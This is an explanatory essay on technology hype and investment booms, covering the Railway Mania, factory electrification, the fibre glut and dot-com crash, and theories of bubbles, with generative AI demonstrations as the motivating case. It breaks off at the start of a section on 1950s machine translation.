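# Hype cycles in new technology and the case of generative AI demonstrations

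## What hype is and how expectations move money

Hype means public claims about a technology's future that run ahead of the evidence available when people make them. The word is usually an insult, but hyped claims may turn out to be true. They move money because investors buy shares and managers sign contracts based on what they expect a technology to do, often years before anyone can measure what it does. In February 2023, for example, Google published an advertisement for its forthcoming chatbot, Bard, which hardly anyone outside the company had used. In the advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. After reporters pointed out the mistake, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8 percent in a day, which took about $100 billion off its market value.

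The Bard advertisement was a demonstration, a staged or selected display that a system's makers use to show what it can do. A good demonstration can establish capability, which is what a system can do at least some of the time. It gives much less information about reliability, which is how often the system does the task correctly under ordinary conditions. A program that drafts a sound contract on one attempt in five has the capability, but a busy law office would have little use for it. Reliability also falls as jobs get longer. If a system gets each step of a ten-step job right 95 percent of the time, independently of the other steps, it gets the whole job right only about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power).

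The perceived gain from a technology is how much its users believe it helps them. The measured gain is the benefit researchers find when they compare work done with and without it. The two can even have opposite signs, because users easily notice the typing a system saves them but may not count the minutes they spend checking its output.

Adoption means regular use in real work. A pilot, which is a limited trial inside an organisation before it decides whether to adopt, does not count. Over time the share of possible users who have adopted a successful technology tends to trace an S: slow at first, steep in the middle, flat as the technology runs out of new users. The usual formula for the curve is A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r the speed of spread and m the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling. The climb can take decades for a general-purpose technology,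 one that spreads across most of the economy, as electricity did, and whose benefits depend on further inventions and reorganisation. (The hype cycle, a chart by the research firm Gartner, plots something else: expectations, over the five stages of trigger, peak, trough, slope and plateau.)

The formula makes it hard to forecast from early figures. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost purely exponential, and K and m affect it only through the combined factor K·e^(−rm). A large market that will mature late can therefore look the same as a small market that will mature soon. For example, suppose two technologies both have r equal to 1 per year. The first will eventually reach everybody and passes its halfway point in year 7, while the second will never reach more than a tenth of the population and passes its halfway point in year 4.7. After two years, 0.67 percent of people use the first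 and 0.63 percent use the second. After seven years, 50 percent use the first and 9 percent use the second.

### Why people act before the evidence exists

Waiting for better figures is often impossible, because nobody can measure how a product is used until somebody has paid for it and people have started using it. The problem is worst for capital spending, the money that goes into long-lived assets such as railways, fibre or data centres, because builders must decide how much to build years before the customers appear.

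A standard approach in economics to an unknown future is to attach probabilities to the outcomes and pick the best bet. In *Imagined futures*, the sociologist Beckert (2013) explains why this fails for new technologies, starting from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under risk, as at a roulette table, a person can list the outcomes and knows their odds. Under uncertainty she cannot, because the outcome depends on inventions nobody has made yet and on other people's future choices. Suppose a stake in a start-up pays twentyfold if the product succeeds and nothing if it fails. The stake is a good buy if the chance of success is above 5 percent, but for a product that nobody has ever sold, there are no data to distinguish a 3 percent chance from an 8 percent one.

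Beckert argues that people in this position act on "fictional expectations", which are images of a future state of the world, usually in the form of a story about how the present will turn into it. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's account of fiction, in which a novelist makes statements without being committed to their truth, and argues that a business plan resembles a novel in one respect: it describes something no one can observe as if it were real. By fictional he does not mean dishonest. Such expectations, he writes, "do not have to be true but must be convincing". Readers go along with a novel by convention, whereas investors go along with a plan because it seems plausible, check it against whatever facts they have, and revise or abandon it if the world turns out otherwise. In a later paper, *What Makes an Imagined Future Credible?* (2024), Beckert states the underlying point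 that there are no future facts.

A shareholder who may sell next month cares what other shareholders will believe then, so she has a reason to act on a story even if she doubts it. This may partly explain why one wrong sentence about a telescope could cost so much, since even investors who thought the error trivial had to consider how others would react.

### From promise to target

Scholars of science and technology have studied this process as the sociology of expectations, the subject of a journal editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when investment has to continue even though nobody has yet demonstrated the product's practical value.

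Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar whose 1993 study underlies much of this work, described a cycle. Engineers or entrepreneurs first make a broad promise, which brings in money and attention and protects the idea for a while from people who would otherwise dismiss it. Next, funders, users and regulators translate the promise into specific requirements, such as a speed, a price or a deadline. The promise becomes an obligation, and customers hold rival firms to it even if those firms never made it. Finally, the backers compare progress with the requirements, the promoters strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise, and the cycle begins again.

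A promise may help to bring about what it predicts, and the simplest cases come from finance. Beckert discusses the investor Jim Rogers, who forecast in November 2011 that gold would rise to $2,400 an ounce. If enough people believe such a forecast and buy, the price rises, and they later credit their own accurate calculation. Expectations can also destroy value. In 1997 investors read a crisis in Thailand as a sign of trouble across Asia and pulled their money out of countries such as Korea, whose economies were very different. The withdrawals caused the trouble the investors expected. Belief is not always enough, however. Gold fell for years after Rogers spoke and first reached $2,400 in 2024.

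### Moore's law

The best-known example from technology is Moore's law, the rule that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every year or two. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, published the first version in 1965. In *Gordon E. Moore*, an interview by Gibbs (1997) for *Scientific American*, Moore said he had only wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits would become the cheapest kind of electronics, which was far from obvious when most of them went into uses such as Minuteman missiles. He plotted the growth in the number of components per chip, saw it doubling every year, and extended the line for ten years, from about 60 components to about 64,000. He told Gibbs that precision was not important to the argument, but the trend held.

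Over the following decades, companies came to treat Moore's forecast as a target. Moore said they put in the effort because "people know they have to stay on that curve to remain competitive." In 1997 Intel was spending about $2.5 billion a year on research and development, which he estimated was about a tenth of the industry's total. He thought the curve had helped Japanese firms, which had struggled while the industry seemed to move at random and became formidable once they could see where it was heading.

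Moore and Intel also worked to make others believe in Moore's law. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Moore's two companies, Intel could keep pace with it only if other firms developed the necessary materials and manufacturing equipment in time. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the national and later international "roadmaps" that fixed the direction and pace of everyone's work. This helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. A shared expectation can coordinate engineers across an industry and also favour the company that promoted it.

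Mollick (2006) shows that Moore's law looks like one accurate prediction partly because people kept changing it. In 1975 Moore revised the doubling time from one year to two. By the early 1980s people in the industry were applying the law to memory chips, which fit the curve, and leaving out microprocessors, which tended to fall below it.

Mollick also reports a case in which shared belief in a technology could not make it work. Moore revised his prediction in 1975 because he expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to reach the market soon and use up the gains available from clever circuit design, so that growth would slow by about 1980. The industry shared this expectation, but the devices failed because natural background radiation disturbed them. Growth slowed to the rate Moore had predicted, but it did so almost at once.

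There is therefore good evidence that Moore's law was self-fulfilling in coordinating firms and setting their timing, since Moore himself described firms spending money to stay on the curve. The evidence is weaker on whether chips would have improved at a similar pace without the law, because there is no second chip industry for comparison. The gold forecast also differs from the chip forecast. A price can rise merely because people believe it will, but a technical forecast comes true only if research and engineering can achieve it, and belief helps by attracting money for that work. Claims about generative AI involve both kinds of forecast. Enthusiasm alone can raise a company's share price, but it makes a chatbot more reliable only if the money it attracts funds research that works.

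### Is hype harmful or necessary?

Many scholars regard hype as wasteful or harmful. The historians Lee Vinsel and Andrew Russell argue in *The Innovation Delusion* (2020) that a fixation on novelty draws resources away from the maintenance that daily life depends on. Jeffrey Funk's *Unicorns, Hype, and Bubbles* (2024) focuses on the money lost on start-ups with enormous valuations and no profits. A bubble is a rise in asset prices beyond what reasonable forecasts of earnings support, followed by a fall. Hype usually accompanies a bubble, but plenty of hype never produces one. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the more political argument that AI hype is a sales pitch that gives employers an excuse to replace workers with inferior substitutes.

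Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies* that hype shapes which futures look possible and fundable, and often narrows the alternatives. In the 1980s, for example, industrial robots got heavy coverage in newspapers and policy papers, while little notice went to programmable logic controllers, the plain boxes that run factory machinery, although they arguably changed more factories.

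Critics of hype, like its promoters, can make claims that go beyond the evidence. Hendrix interviewed three critics for *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (2026). One, the sociologist Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, made the fair point that few people have the standing or the platforms to start a wave of hype. But he also called AI "incapable of delivering the profit that it promises", a forecast that nobody had the evidence to settle in March 2026. Another, the political scientist Jascha Bareis, admitted that critics who attack a sensational claim give it more of the attention that sustains it.

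The case for hype begins with uncertainty. *Imagined Futures* (Beckert, 2016) argues that stories about the future help drive capitalism. Growth comes largely from innovation, and entrepreneurs cannot deduce innovations from existing knowledge, so someone has to imagine them and persuade others before proof is possible. If investors funded only what the evidence already supported, they would fund small improvements to existing products. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that people take on projects they would otherwise avoid because they underestimate the difficulty, and then find resourcefulness they had not counted on.

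This argument shows that some commitment ahead of the evidence is unavoidable, but supporters sometimes overstate it, and it does not show that louder claims produce better technologies. Much of the support for it comes from technologies that succeeded, whose early exaggerations look wise in retrospect. A fair test would also count the failures and ask what the same money and talent would have done elsewhere. That last question is hard for critics too, since a failed venture is a waste only if a better use for its funds was available and somebody could have recognised it at the time. Beckert himself concedes to the critics that people who profit from others' expectations have a reason to tell stories they do not believe, and he thinks flawed stories can survive for a long time when powerful interests support them.

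Pollock and Williams (2026), in *After Hype*, propose studying hype without deciding in advance whether it is true. They take the principle from the sociology of science, where David Bloor argued in 1976 that scholars should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. For hype, this means tracing from the start who made a claim, who found it credible and with what tools, what money moved, and how the promoters adjusted the story when results fell short. Researchers who already know how a venture turned out tend to see its early promises as vision if it succeeded and deceit if it failed.

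Pollock and Williams draw their material from the digital economy, where they distinguish "hype in the wild", as in the dotcom boom of the late 1990s, from a "tamed" kind that firms such as Gartner now sort, rank and sell. One of their cases is Juvo, a financial technology company that offered a digital financial identity to people with little access to banks. Its first pitch failed to win over industry analysts. Juvo then recast itself as a provider of "financial identity as a service", a label that fitted the analysts' categories, and won their endorsement and a partnership with Mastercard. According to Pollock and Williams, analyst firms treated generative AI similarly in 2024, dividing the field within months into parts such as autonomous coding and AI safety tooling, each with its own adoption curve.

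They conclude that hype is a resource to which firms have unequal access, since those in the established North American centres know best how to present themselves to analysts. Their method suits a historian or a sociologist, who can leave open whether a claim is true. An investor or a manager cannot do so for long, and an analyst's endorsement shows that a story has persuaded a professional audience but does not show that the product works.

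## Investment booms in railways, electricity and the internet, 1840 to 2002

Railways, electric power and the internet became about as important as their promoters expected, but many investors lost money because they misjudged how soon customers would come, how many there would be, or which companies would profit. For each boom, we know what engineers had already made to work, what people forecast, how much they invested and what remained afterwards.

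### The British Railway Mania

British investors in the 1840s had recently seen railways succeed and the sceptics proved wrong. Robert Stephenson's *Rocket* won a public locomotive contest that the directors of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held at Rainhill in October 1829. Their line opened the next year, and from 1835 it paid dividends of 9 to 10 percent a year. Companies built about sixty more railways over the following decade, most of them after a burst of speculation in 1836 and 1837. Share prices crashed, but the lines made money once they opened. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the episode as a wildly speculative mania that was nevertheless profitable for investors.

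They had also seen good forecasts. Promoters in the 1830s hired "traffic takers", who studied the existing road and canal traffic along a route to estimate what a railway would earn. The estimates were remarkably accurate. In the next decade the same method failed badly, partly because it took little account of competition between railways.

Nobody published a forecast for the whole industry, so Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, infers what shareholders must have assumed. In 1845 all British railways together took in £6 million. Enthusiasts expected the network to grow from about 2,400 miles to between 20,000 and 30,000 by about 1850. For the shares to pay as hoped, revenue had to reach about £60 million by 1850 or 1852, which would have been more than a tenth of the national economy and about equal to the total tax burden. Actual revenue in 1852 was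 £15 million. Odlyzko compares the investors to people planning to pack between 150,000 and 300,000 spectators into a ballpark with 50,000 seats, a mistake that anyone could catch without predicting the exact attendance. He argues that hardly anyone checked whether the required revenue was possible because both promoters and critics were preoccupied with whether the country could build so many lines so quickly.

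Each railway line needed an act of Parliament, and Parliament approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Investors paid a small deposit when they subscribed and the rest in instalments, known as calls, as the builders needed the money. Spending therefore peaked two years after share prices, at about £44 million in 1847. That year private investors put more than twice as much into railways as the government spent on its armed forces. By 1850 few shareholders wanted to spend more, but so much money had already gone into half-built lines that finishing them for a small return was better than abandoning them.

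The new railway lines cost more and earned less than promised. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) compares the promises with the results for new lines in general and for the East Anglian Railway, one of the worst cases.

| Per mile of line | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost, new lines generally | about £20,000 | £30,000 to £40,000 |
| Yearly revenue, new lines generally | about £2,000 | £1,000 to £1,500 |
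| Construction cost, East Anglian | £8,786 | £18,342 |
| Yearly revenue, East Anglian | £1,070 | £687 |

A typical new line would have taken in 10 percent of its cost each year, before running expenses, if the promised figures had been right. It actually took in 2.5 to 5 percent, at a time when government bonds yielded about 3 percent.

Established companies suffered too, since they had joined the expansion. Receipts at the ten largest rose by 44 percent between 1847 and 1850, but their mileage rose by 110 percent. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) gives an index of railway shares that fell from 1,984 in August 1845 to 673 in April 1850, a loss of 66 percent. Charlotte Brontë owned shares that had risen from £50 to £120 and were worth £20 when she wrote about them in late 1849. Dividends offset only a little of the losses.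 According to figures in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012), somebody who bought the established railways at the start of 1843 and reinvested the dividends had gained about 7 percent by the end of 1850, while other shares returned 57 percent. Somebody who bought at the peak had lost about 44 percent.

The public blamed fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko thinks the fraud only hid the losses for a while, because well-run companies saw their profits fall sharply too. Most of the investors were not naive, either. Campbell and Turner studied the lists of subscribers to new lines that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. Merchants supplied 30.7 percent of the capital, while clergymen and women, the traditional victims in stories about the Mania, supplied 1.2 percent. However, some of these original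 subscribers may quickly have sold their shares to less experienced buyers.

The length of track open in Britain tripled, from 2,057 miles in 1843 to 6,123 in 1850. *The Economist* wrote in 1855 that the railways were a credit to the country mechanically, but that "commercially, they are great failures." Modern historians criticise the network for having too many lines between the same places. Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planners in the 1840s would probably have done worse, because few people then understood how traffic would grow.

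The long-run forecast was roughly right. Britain's railway revenue had reached £109 million a year by 1905, and its network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s. In 1845 the writer William Aytoun satirised the Mania in a story about an absurd railway through an empty Scottish glen, but by 1894 two railways ran through the valley that readers believed was his model.

### Electricity and the factory

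Electricity also had share bubbles. In the spring of 1882, after exhibitions of electric lighting in Paris and London, investors bid up the shares of companies that held licences for the American inventor Charles Brush's arc lamps, and the shares collapsed within months. In the 1920s investors put large sums into American holding companies that controlled regional power utilities. The best known of these, Samuel Insull's, failed in 1932, though the power stations kept running under new owners.

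The example economists cite most often, however, is the long delay before factories benefited from electricity. Generating stations and electric motors both worked by the mid-1880s, but in 1899 motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). Their share was just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, grew by less than 1 percent a year in American manufacturing for about three decades before the end of the First World War, and by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

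The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He was responding to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David began with the steam-powered factory, where one large engine turned iron or steel shafts running the length of the building, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Everything turned whenever the engine ran, even if only one machine was in use, and a repair to one section could stop the whole plant. Walls and ceilings had to be strong enough to carry the shafts. Builders often stacked several floors around the engine, and managers placed machines where the shafts could reach them, regardless of the order of the work.

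The first factories to adopt electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor that turned the same shafts, which saved little except some fuel. Later, many adopted "group drive", in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor and the shafts could be removed. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how firms could then put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved quickly in one direction instead of back and forth. Firms could also alter or repair one department without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, likewise concludes that the saving in energy mattered less than the greater output from each unit of labour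 and capital.

Factory owners often had good reason to delay switching to electricity. Suppose an old mill costs $90 a day to run and has no resale value, while a new electric plant would cost $75 a day to run and $25 a day to finance. The owner saves money by keeping the old mill, even though a new firm building from scratch would choose electricity. David and Wright think this is the main reason for slow adoption before the 1920s. Power from utilities was also expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when its price fell substantially in real terms. After the First World War, favourable investment conditions let many firms build new plants, which they could design around small motors from the start.

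David and Wright themselves point out limits to the electrical explanation. Mass immigration from Europe ended during the war and Congress then restricted it by law, so after 1920 the hourly wage in industry was 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour better, and they raised their hiring standards. Henry Ford's assembly methods also spread in these years. The gains were unusually widespread. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 broad groups of industries, and the industries that electrified more also tended to get more out of their capital. This pattern supports a common cause such as electricity, but higher wages also affected every industry, so it cannot separate the two effects.

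People often cite the dynamo to defend a technology that has not yet produced gains, but a worthless technology would also show no gain for thirty years. Electricity was different because engineers could point to a specific obstacle, the shafts and the buildings around them, and a few new plants showed what happened when it was gone. David did not treat success as automatic, and he warned that firms can spend heavily on changes they later abandon. He also described how enthusiasts see a distant future clearly but overlook the obstacles just ahead, after which disappointed observers dismiss the technology as hype. Economists now call the dip and later rise in measured productivity during such a transition the productivity J-curve.

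### The internet and the fibre glut

By 1995 the web browser had made the internet usable by people with no technical training, and traffic briefly surged. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* estimates that it doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996. From 1997 it again doubled about once a year, as it had in the early 1990s, but people kept citing the faster rate. A 1998 Commerce Department report, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), put the doubling time at 100 days. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and cited this as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand within the next few years.

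Traffic grows eightfold in three years if it doubles every year, and nearly 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days. Odlyzko tested the claim by projecting it forward from the end of 1994, when the government still ran the backbone and measured it well. The network then carried about 15 terabytes a month. If traffic had doubled every three months until the end of 2000, it would have been enough for 500 million users to each receive 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and were online for less than an hour a day. The calculation needed only arithmetic and public figures, like the revenue calculation for the railways.

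Some of the error came from a misunderstanding. The claim originated largely with executives of UUNET, a backbone company owned by WorldCom. In an email to a mailing list of network operators, Odlyzko (2010) explained that for most of the period from 1997 to 2001 these executives were describing the capacity of their own network. Listeners took them to mean traffic on the whole internet. A company can double its capacity as often as its lenders allow, so growth in capacity is weak evidence of how much customers will use. The Swiss academic network SWITCH provides a small test of whether added capacity creates demand. When it tripled the capacity of its congested link to the United States in December 1998, traffic rose sharply for a short time and then returned to its usual growth rate, which averaged 88 percent a year between 1996 and 2001.

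More than a dozen companies built expensive networks because of the claim, according to a news report reproduced in Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*. Each could plan for a large share of the same imaginary traffic. New equipment also let one strand of glass carry many signals on different wavelengths of light, so capacity would have grown quickly even without new cables. In a statement that *The Economist* published in 2003, Odlyzko put the waste at $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. His later work, however, gives a lower figure for the American long-distance networks, on the order of $100 billion. European phone companies separately paid about €100 billion for licences to run third-generation mobile services.

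Stock market investors acted on even less evidence, bidding up the shares of firms that changed their names to include ".com" or something similar. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, found that these firms had abnormal returns of about 74 percent over the ten days around the announcement, meaning gains beyond those expected from movements in the wider market. The effect was similar for firms that did a lot of business on the internet and firms that did almost none, and it did not fade in the following months. The name changes took place in 1998 and 1999, however, so the study could not show whether the gains would outlast the boom. A 2005 follow-up by Cooper, Rau and three other colleagues found that after the crash, firms gained from removing ".com" from their names.

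The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 78 percent from its close of 5,049 on March 10, 2000 to 1,114 on October 9, 2002. It did not close above its 2000 peak until April 2015. Boo.com, a fashion retailer, collapsed in May 2000. The network builder Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom did so that July after admitting to an enormous accounting fraud.

Companies needed more than a good idea to survive. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90 percent, but the company survived on €690 million it had borrowed from European investors in February 2000, a month before the peak. eBay was already profitable. The travel site Priceline lost about 99 percent of its value and later grew into Booking Holdings, one of the largest travel companies in the world. Investors who bought shares at the peak in Cisco, which sold much of the internet's equipment, were right about the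 internet and the company but still overpaid. Cisco kept its customers and profits, yet its shares did not pass their March 2000 peak until December 2025.

Google's success was hard to foresee. It was a private company throughout the crash, and few people thought search could make much money. Yahoo, then the leading portal, bought its search results from outside suppliers. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had argued in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be biased against their users. They changed their minds, and advertising made them rich. In other cases, forecasts were too low as well as too high. In the early 1980s the consultancy McKinsey predicted 800,000 American mobile phone subscribers by 2000, but there were more than 100 million.

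Odlyzko warned in *Internet growth myths*, a set of slides from the time, that traffic doubling once a year would take years to fill the fibre, and that capacity would be scarce in the last stretch to the customer. The fibre stayed in the ground, and new owners bought bankrupt companies' networks at a fraction of their cost. Cheap long-distance capacity helped later services, but lenders and shareholders bore the loss.

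### Why prices can soar and crash without folly

A price that rises and then collapses looks like the work of fools. It may not be, because an investor who knows that a company's future is uncertain has a good reason to pay more for it than she would if she knew it would do moderately well. A standard formula for the value of a share shows why. Let D be the dividend a year from now, r the yearly return that investors require, and g the rate at which the dividend will grow for ever. Then

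price = D / (r − g).

Suppose D = 1 and r = 10 percent. If everybody knows that g is 5 percent, the price is 1/0.05 = 20. If g is instead equally likely to be 2 percent or 8 percent, the average growth rate is still 5 percent, but the share is worth 1/0.08 = 12.5 if growth is slow and 1/0.02 = 50 if it is fast. A fair price today is the average of the two, 31.25.

The uncertainty alone has raised the price by more than half, from 20 to 31.25, because fast growth would add much more to the share's value than slow growth would take away. When investors learn which it will be, the price either rises 60 percent to 50 or falls 60 percent to 12.5. In the bad case, a chart would show the price climbing as the new technology appeared and then collapsing, even though everybody had valued the share correctly on what they knew.

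The financial economists Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi built a fuller model on this idea and applied it to the dot-com years in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006). They calculated how uncertain investors would have to be about future profits for the peak prices to be fair, and judged that level of uncertainty high but plausible. It was also consistent with the shares' large daily price swings, which make sense if each piece of news could change a long-run forecast. The formula above exaggerates the effect, since no company can grow at 8 percent for ever without outgrowing the economy. In their model, a firm's unusual profits eventually end.

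In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi added a reason that prices can fall even when the technology succeeds. At first a new technology is small, and its failure would do little harm to an investor who owns many kinds of shares. As it becomes likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, its risks spread to the whole market, and investors can no longer avoid them by diversifying. They then demand a higher return. In the example with g known to be 5 percent, raising r from 10 to 12 percent cuts the price from 20 to about 14.3, with no bad news about the technology. Pástor and Veronesi found price patterns of this kind among American railroads before the Civil War and internet firms around 2000. They also argued that such a pattern looks predictable only in hindsight, because people study the technologies that did transform the economy.

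### Evidence that investors did misprice shares

In *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, Campbell and Turner (2010) tested the 2009 explanation using a daily share price index for the British Railway Mania and found little evidence for it.

In a later paper, Campbell defends the investors on different grounds. For each of 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, he compared the prices of railway shares, relative to their dividends, with those of banks, insurers, canals and other companies. On a simple comparison, railways looked overpriced in 80 weeks. The overpricing disappeared once he allowed for dividend growth over the next two years, but reappeared in 41 weeks when he allowed for growth up to six years ahead. He concludes that investors foresaw growth over the next year or two quite well, but not growth beyond that, and that they priced railways consistently given those short-sighted expectations.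 Because he used actual dividend growth as a stand-in for expected growth, his method cannot show what any investor believed.

Campbell and Odlyzko disagree about how much investors could have known. Campbell rightly stresses that the potato blight of 1845 and the financial crisis of 1847 were hard to predict. But Parliament's approvals of new lines were public, and they alone implied a glut. Odlyzko has the better case on the industry as a whole, because the revenue it required was close to impossible. Campbell is more persuasive on the narrower point that buyers did not value an existing railway more highly than an existing bank with the same prospects.

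The clearest evidence of mispricing comes from cases in the internet boom where uncertainty about the future cannot explain the prices. In March 2000 the equipment maker 3Com sold about 5 percent of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, and announced that it would later give the rest to its own shareholders, at about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. At the end of the first day of trading, Palm closed at $95 and 3Com at $82, although a 3Com share carried a right to about $145 worth of Palm. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with plenty of cash, was worth roughly minus $63 a share. In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003), which covers this and similar cases, Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler pointed out that doubts about Palm's future could not explain the gap, since both share prices depended on Palm's value. Traders would normally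 close such a gap by borrowing and selling the expensive share and buying the cheap one. But too few Palm shares were available to borrow, and borrowing them was expensive, so the gap took months to close.

The gains that followed ".com" name changes are nearly as hard to explain by uncertainty. If the new names had signalled real changes of strategy, firms with real internet business should have gained the most, and they did not. Rau, who co-wrote the study, attributes the gains to investors in hot markets buying anything with even a vague connection to the fashionable industry.

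The Palm and name-change cases show that professional traders could not be relied on to correct even obvious pricing errors at the time. This weakens any argument that prices must have been sensible because so many clever people were trading. The cases do not prove that the whole Nasdaq was overpriced by a particular amount, since Palm was one stock and the firms that changed their names were mostly small.

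### Which technologies have bubbles

Most studies of bubbles leave out technologies that never had one, which makes it impossible to tell what sets the two groups apart. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, of the University of Maryland, tried to fix this in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) by collecting eighty-eight technologies from about 150 years and identifying which had set off a speculative boom and bust in shares. Aeroplanes, broadcast radio and transistors did, while lasers, FM radio and the refrigerant Freon became important without one. A different sample gives a rough idea of how common bubbles are. In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), Alina Sorescu and her colleagues applied a statistical test to 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and identified bubbles in 73 percent of them. That share depends heavily on which innovations are included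 and how large a rise and fall must be to count as a bubble.

Goldfarb and Kirsch found four conditions that made a bubble more likely. The first is uncertainty about how the technology will make money, and for whom. The second is "pure plays", companies tied so closely to one technology that buying their shares is a bet on it. Lasers, by contrast, were usually made by large, diversified companies, so the public had few ways to bet on lasers alone. The third is a supply of attentive novice investors, and the fourth is a persuasive story centered on the technology.

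Charles Lindbergh's flight from New York to Paris in May 1927 illustrates how these conditions work together. It was a demonstration in the strict sense. It proved that a skilled pilot in a specially built aircraft could cross the Atlantic nonstop, but gave almost no information about whether an airline could carry passengers at a profit. But the news reached the public all at once, while many newcomers were entering the stock market and aircraft makers had shares for sale. Aviation stocks soared over the next two years and crashed with the rest of the market in 1929.

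The three booms fit the conditions fairly well, except for the role of novice investors in the Railway Mania. A railway company in 1845 and a dot-com in 1999 were both pure plays, and each industry had a slogan for why the old rules no longer applied, "railway speed" and "Internet time" respectively. The electric motor in a factory, by contrast, was a component that thousands of manufacturers bought for their own use, and its slow spread through industry set off no comparable mania. Online brokerages brought many novices into the market in the late 1990s, but on Campbell and Turner's figures, novices supplied little of the original capital for the Railway Mania.

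Goldfarb and Kirsch could reduce but not remove the effect of hindsight on their checklist, because whoever judges whether a story was persuasive usually knows whether people were persuaded. The four conditions are also a poor guide to when a crash will come. All four were present in American internet shares at the start of 1996, yet somebody who bought the Nasdaq index then would still have been slightly ahead at the bottom of the crash in 2002.

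### Installation and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez gives bubbles a larger role. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) she argues that industrial economies have gone through five technological revolutions, each lasting about half a century and divided into the same two periods. She dates each revolution from an event that made the new possibilities visible, such as the Rainhill contest of 1829 for steam and railways, or Intel's first microprocessor of 1971 for computers and telecommunications.

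In the first period, which she calls installation, financiers take the lead and fund far more new industry and infrastructure than customers yet need. The period ends in a frenzy and a crash. The crash leads to a turning point, when governments rewrite the rules, for example on accounting or banking. In the second period, deployment, established producers take over from the financiers and use the now cheap infrastructure to spread the technology through the rest of the economy. Growth is steadier and more widely shared. On this account, a bubble is a costly way to get infrastructure that cautious investors would have built too slowly, and Victorian Britain prospered on railways that the shareholders of the 1840s had overpaid for.

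Perez's scheme fits the railways well, and it explains why a crash is poor evidence that a technology has failed. But it has serious weaknesses: it rests on only five cases, and Perez chose their starting dates knowing how each had turned out. It also fits electricity badly. Perez places electricity's early growth in a revolution of steel and heavy engineering that began in 1875, but the large productivity gain from factory motors came in the 1920s. In her scheme, broad productivity gains should come during deployment, but the 1920s are the speculative installation period of the next revolution, that of oil and the car.

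The internet also fits Perez's theory poorly. The crash of 2000 was followed by another financial crisis in 2008, and Perez later treated the two as a double bubble at a single turning point. American productivity growth sped up from about 1995 but slowed again after about 2005, when deployment should have been bringing benefits. If a turning point can last a decade and a golden age can fail to arrive on time, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

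Goldfarb and Kirsch identify technologies, including lasers and FM radio, that spread without a bubble. These cases bear on her claim that speculation is useful, as does the history of railways outside Britain. Odlyzko notes that governments in every other country, including the United States, were heavily involved in financing railways, whereas British lines relied almost entirely on private investors. A mania was therefore one of several ways to pay for a railway network, although public finance had its own scandals and wasted lines.

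What a boom leaves behind is also more useful if it lasts. A railway embankment built in 1847 could carry trains for a century or more, and optical fibre laid in 1999 could sit unused for years and then carry far more traffic with new equipment at each end. The chips that account for much of the AI spending since 2023 lose their value much faster, so anyone who bought them cheaply after a crash would have less time to use them.

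## Early demonstrations of computers and AI, 1954 to 1993

Railway and internet companies raised much of their money by selling shares, but early researchers in machine translation and artificial intelligence (AI) relied mainly on governments. Officials could rarely assess a program's code, but they could see what it did in a demonstration. A striking demonstration could bring in years of grants, which could end if later results disappointed. People in the field came to call the periods of low funding "AI winters".

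### Translating Russian in 1954

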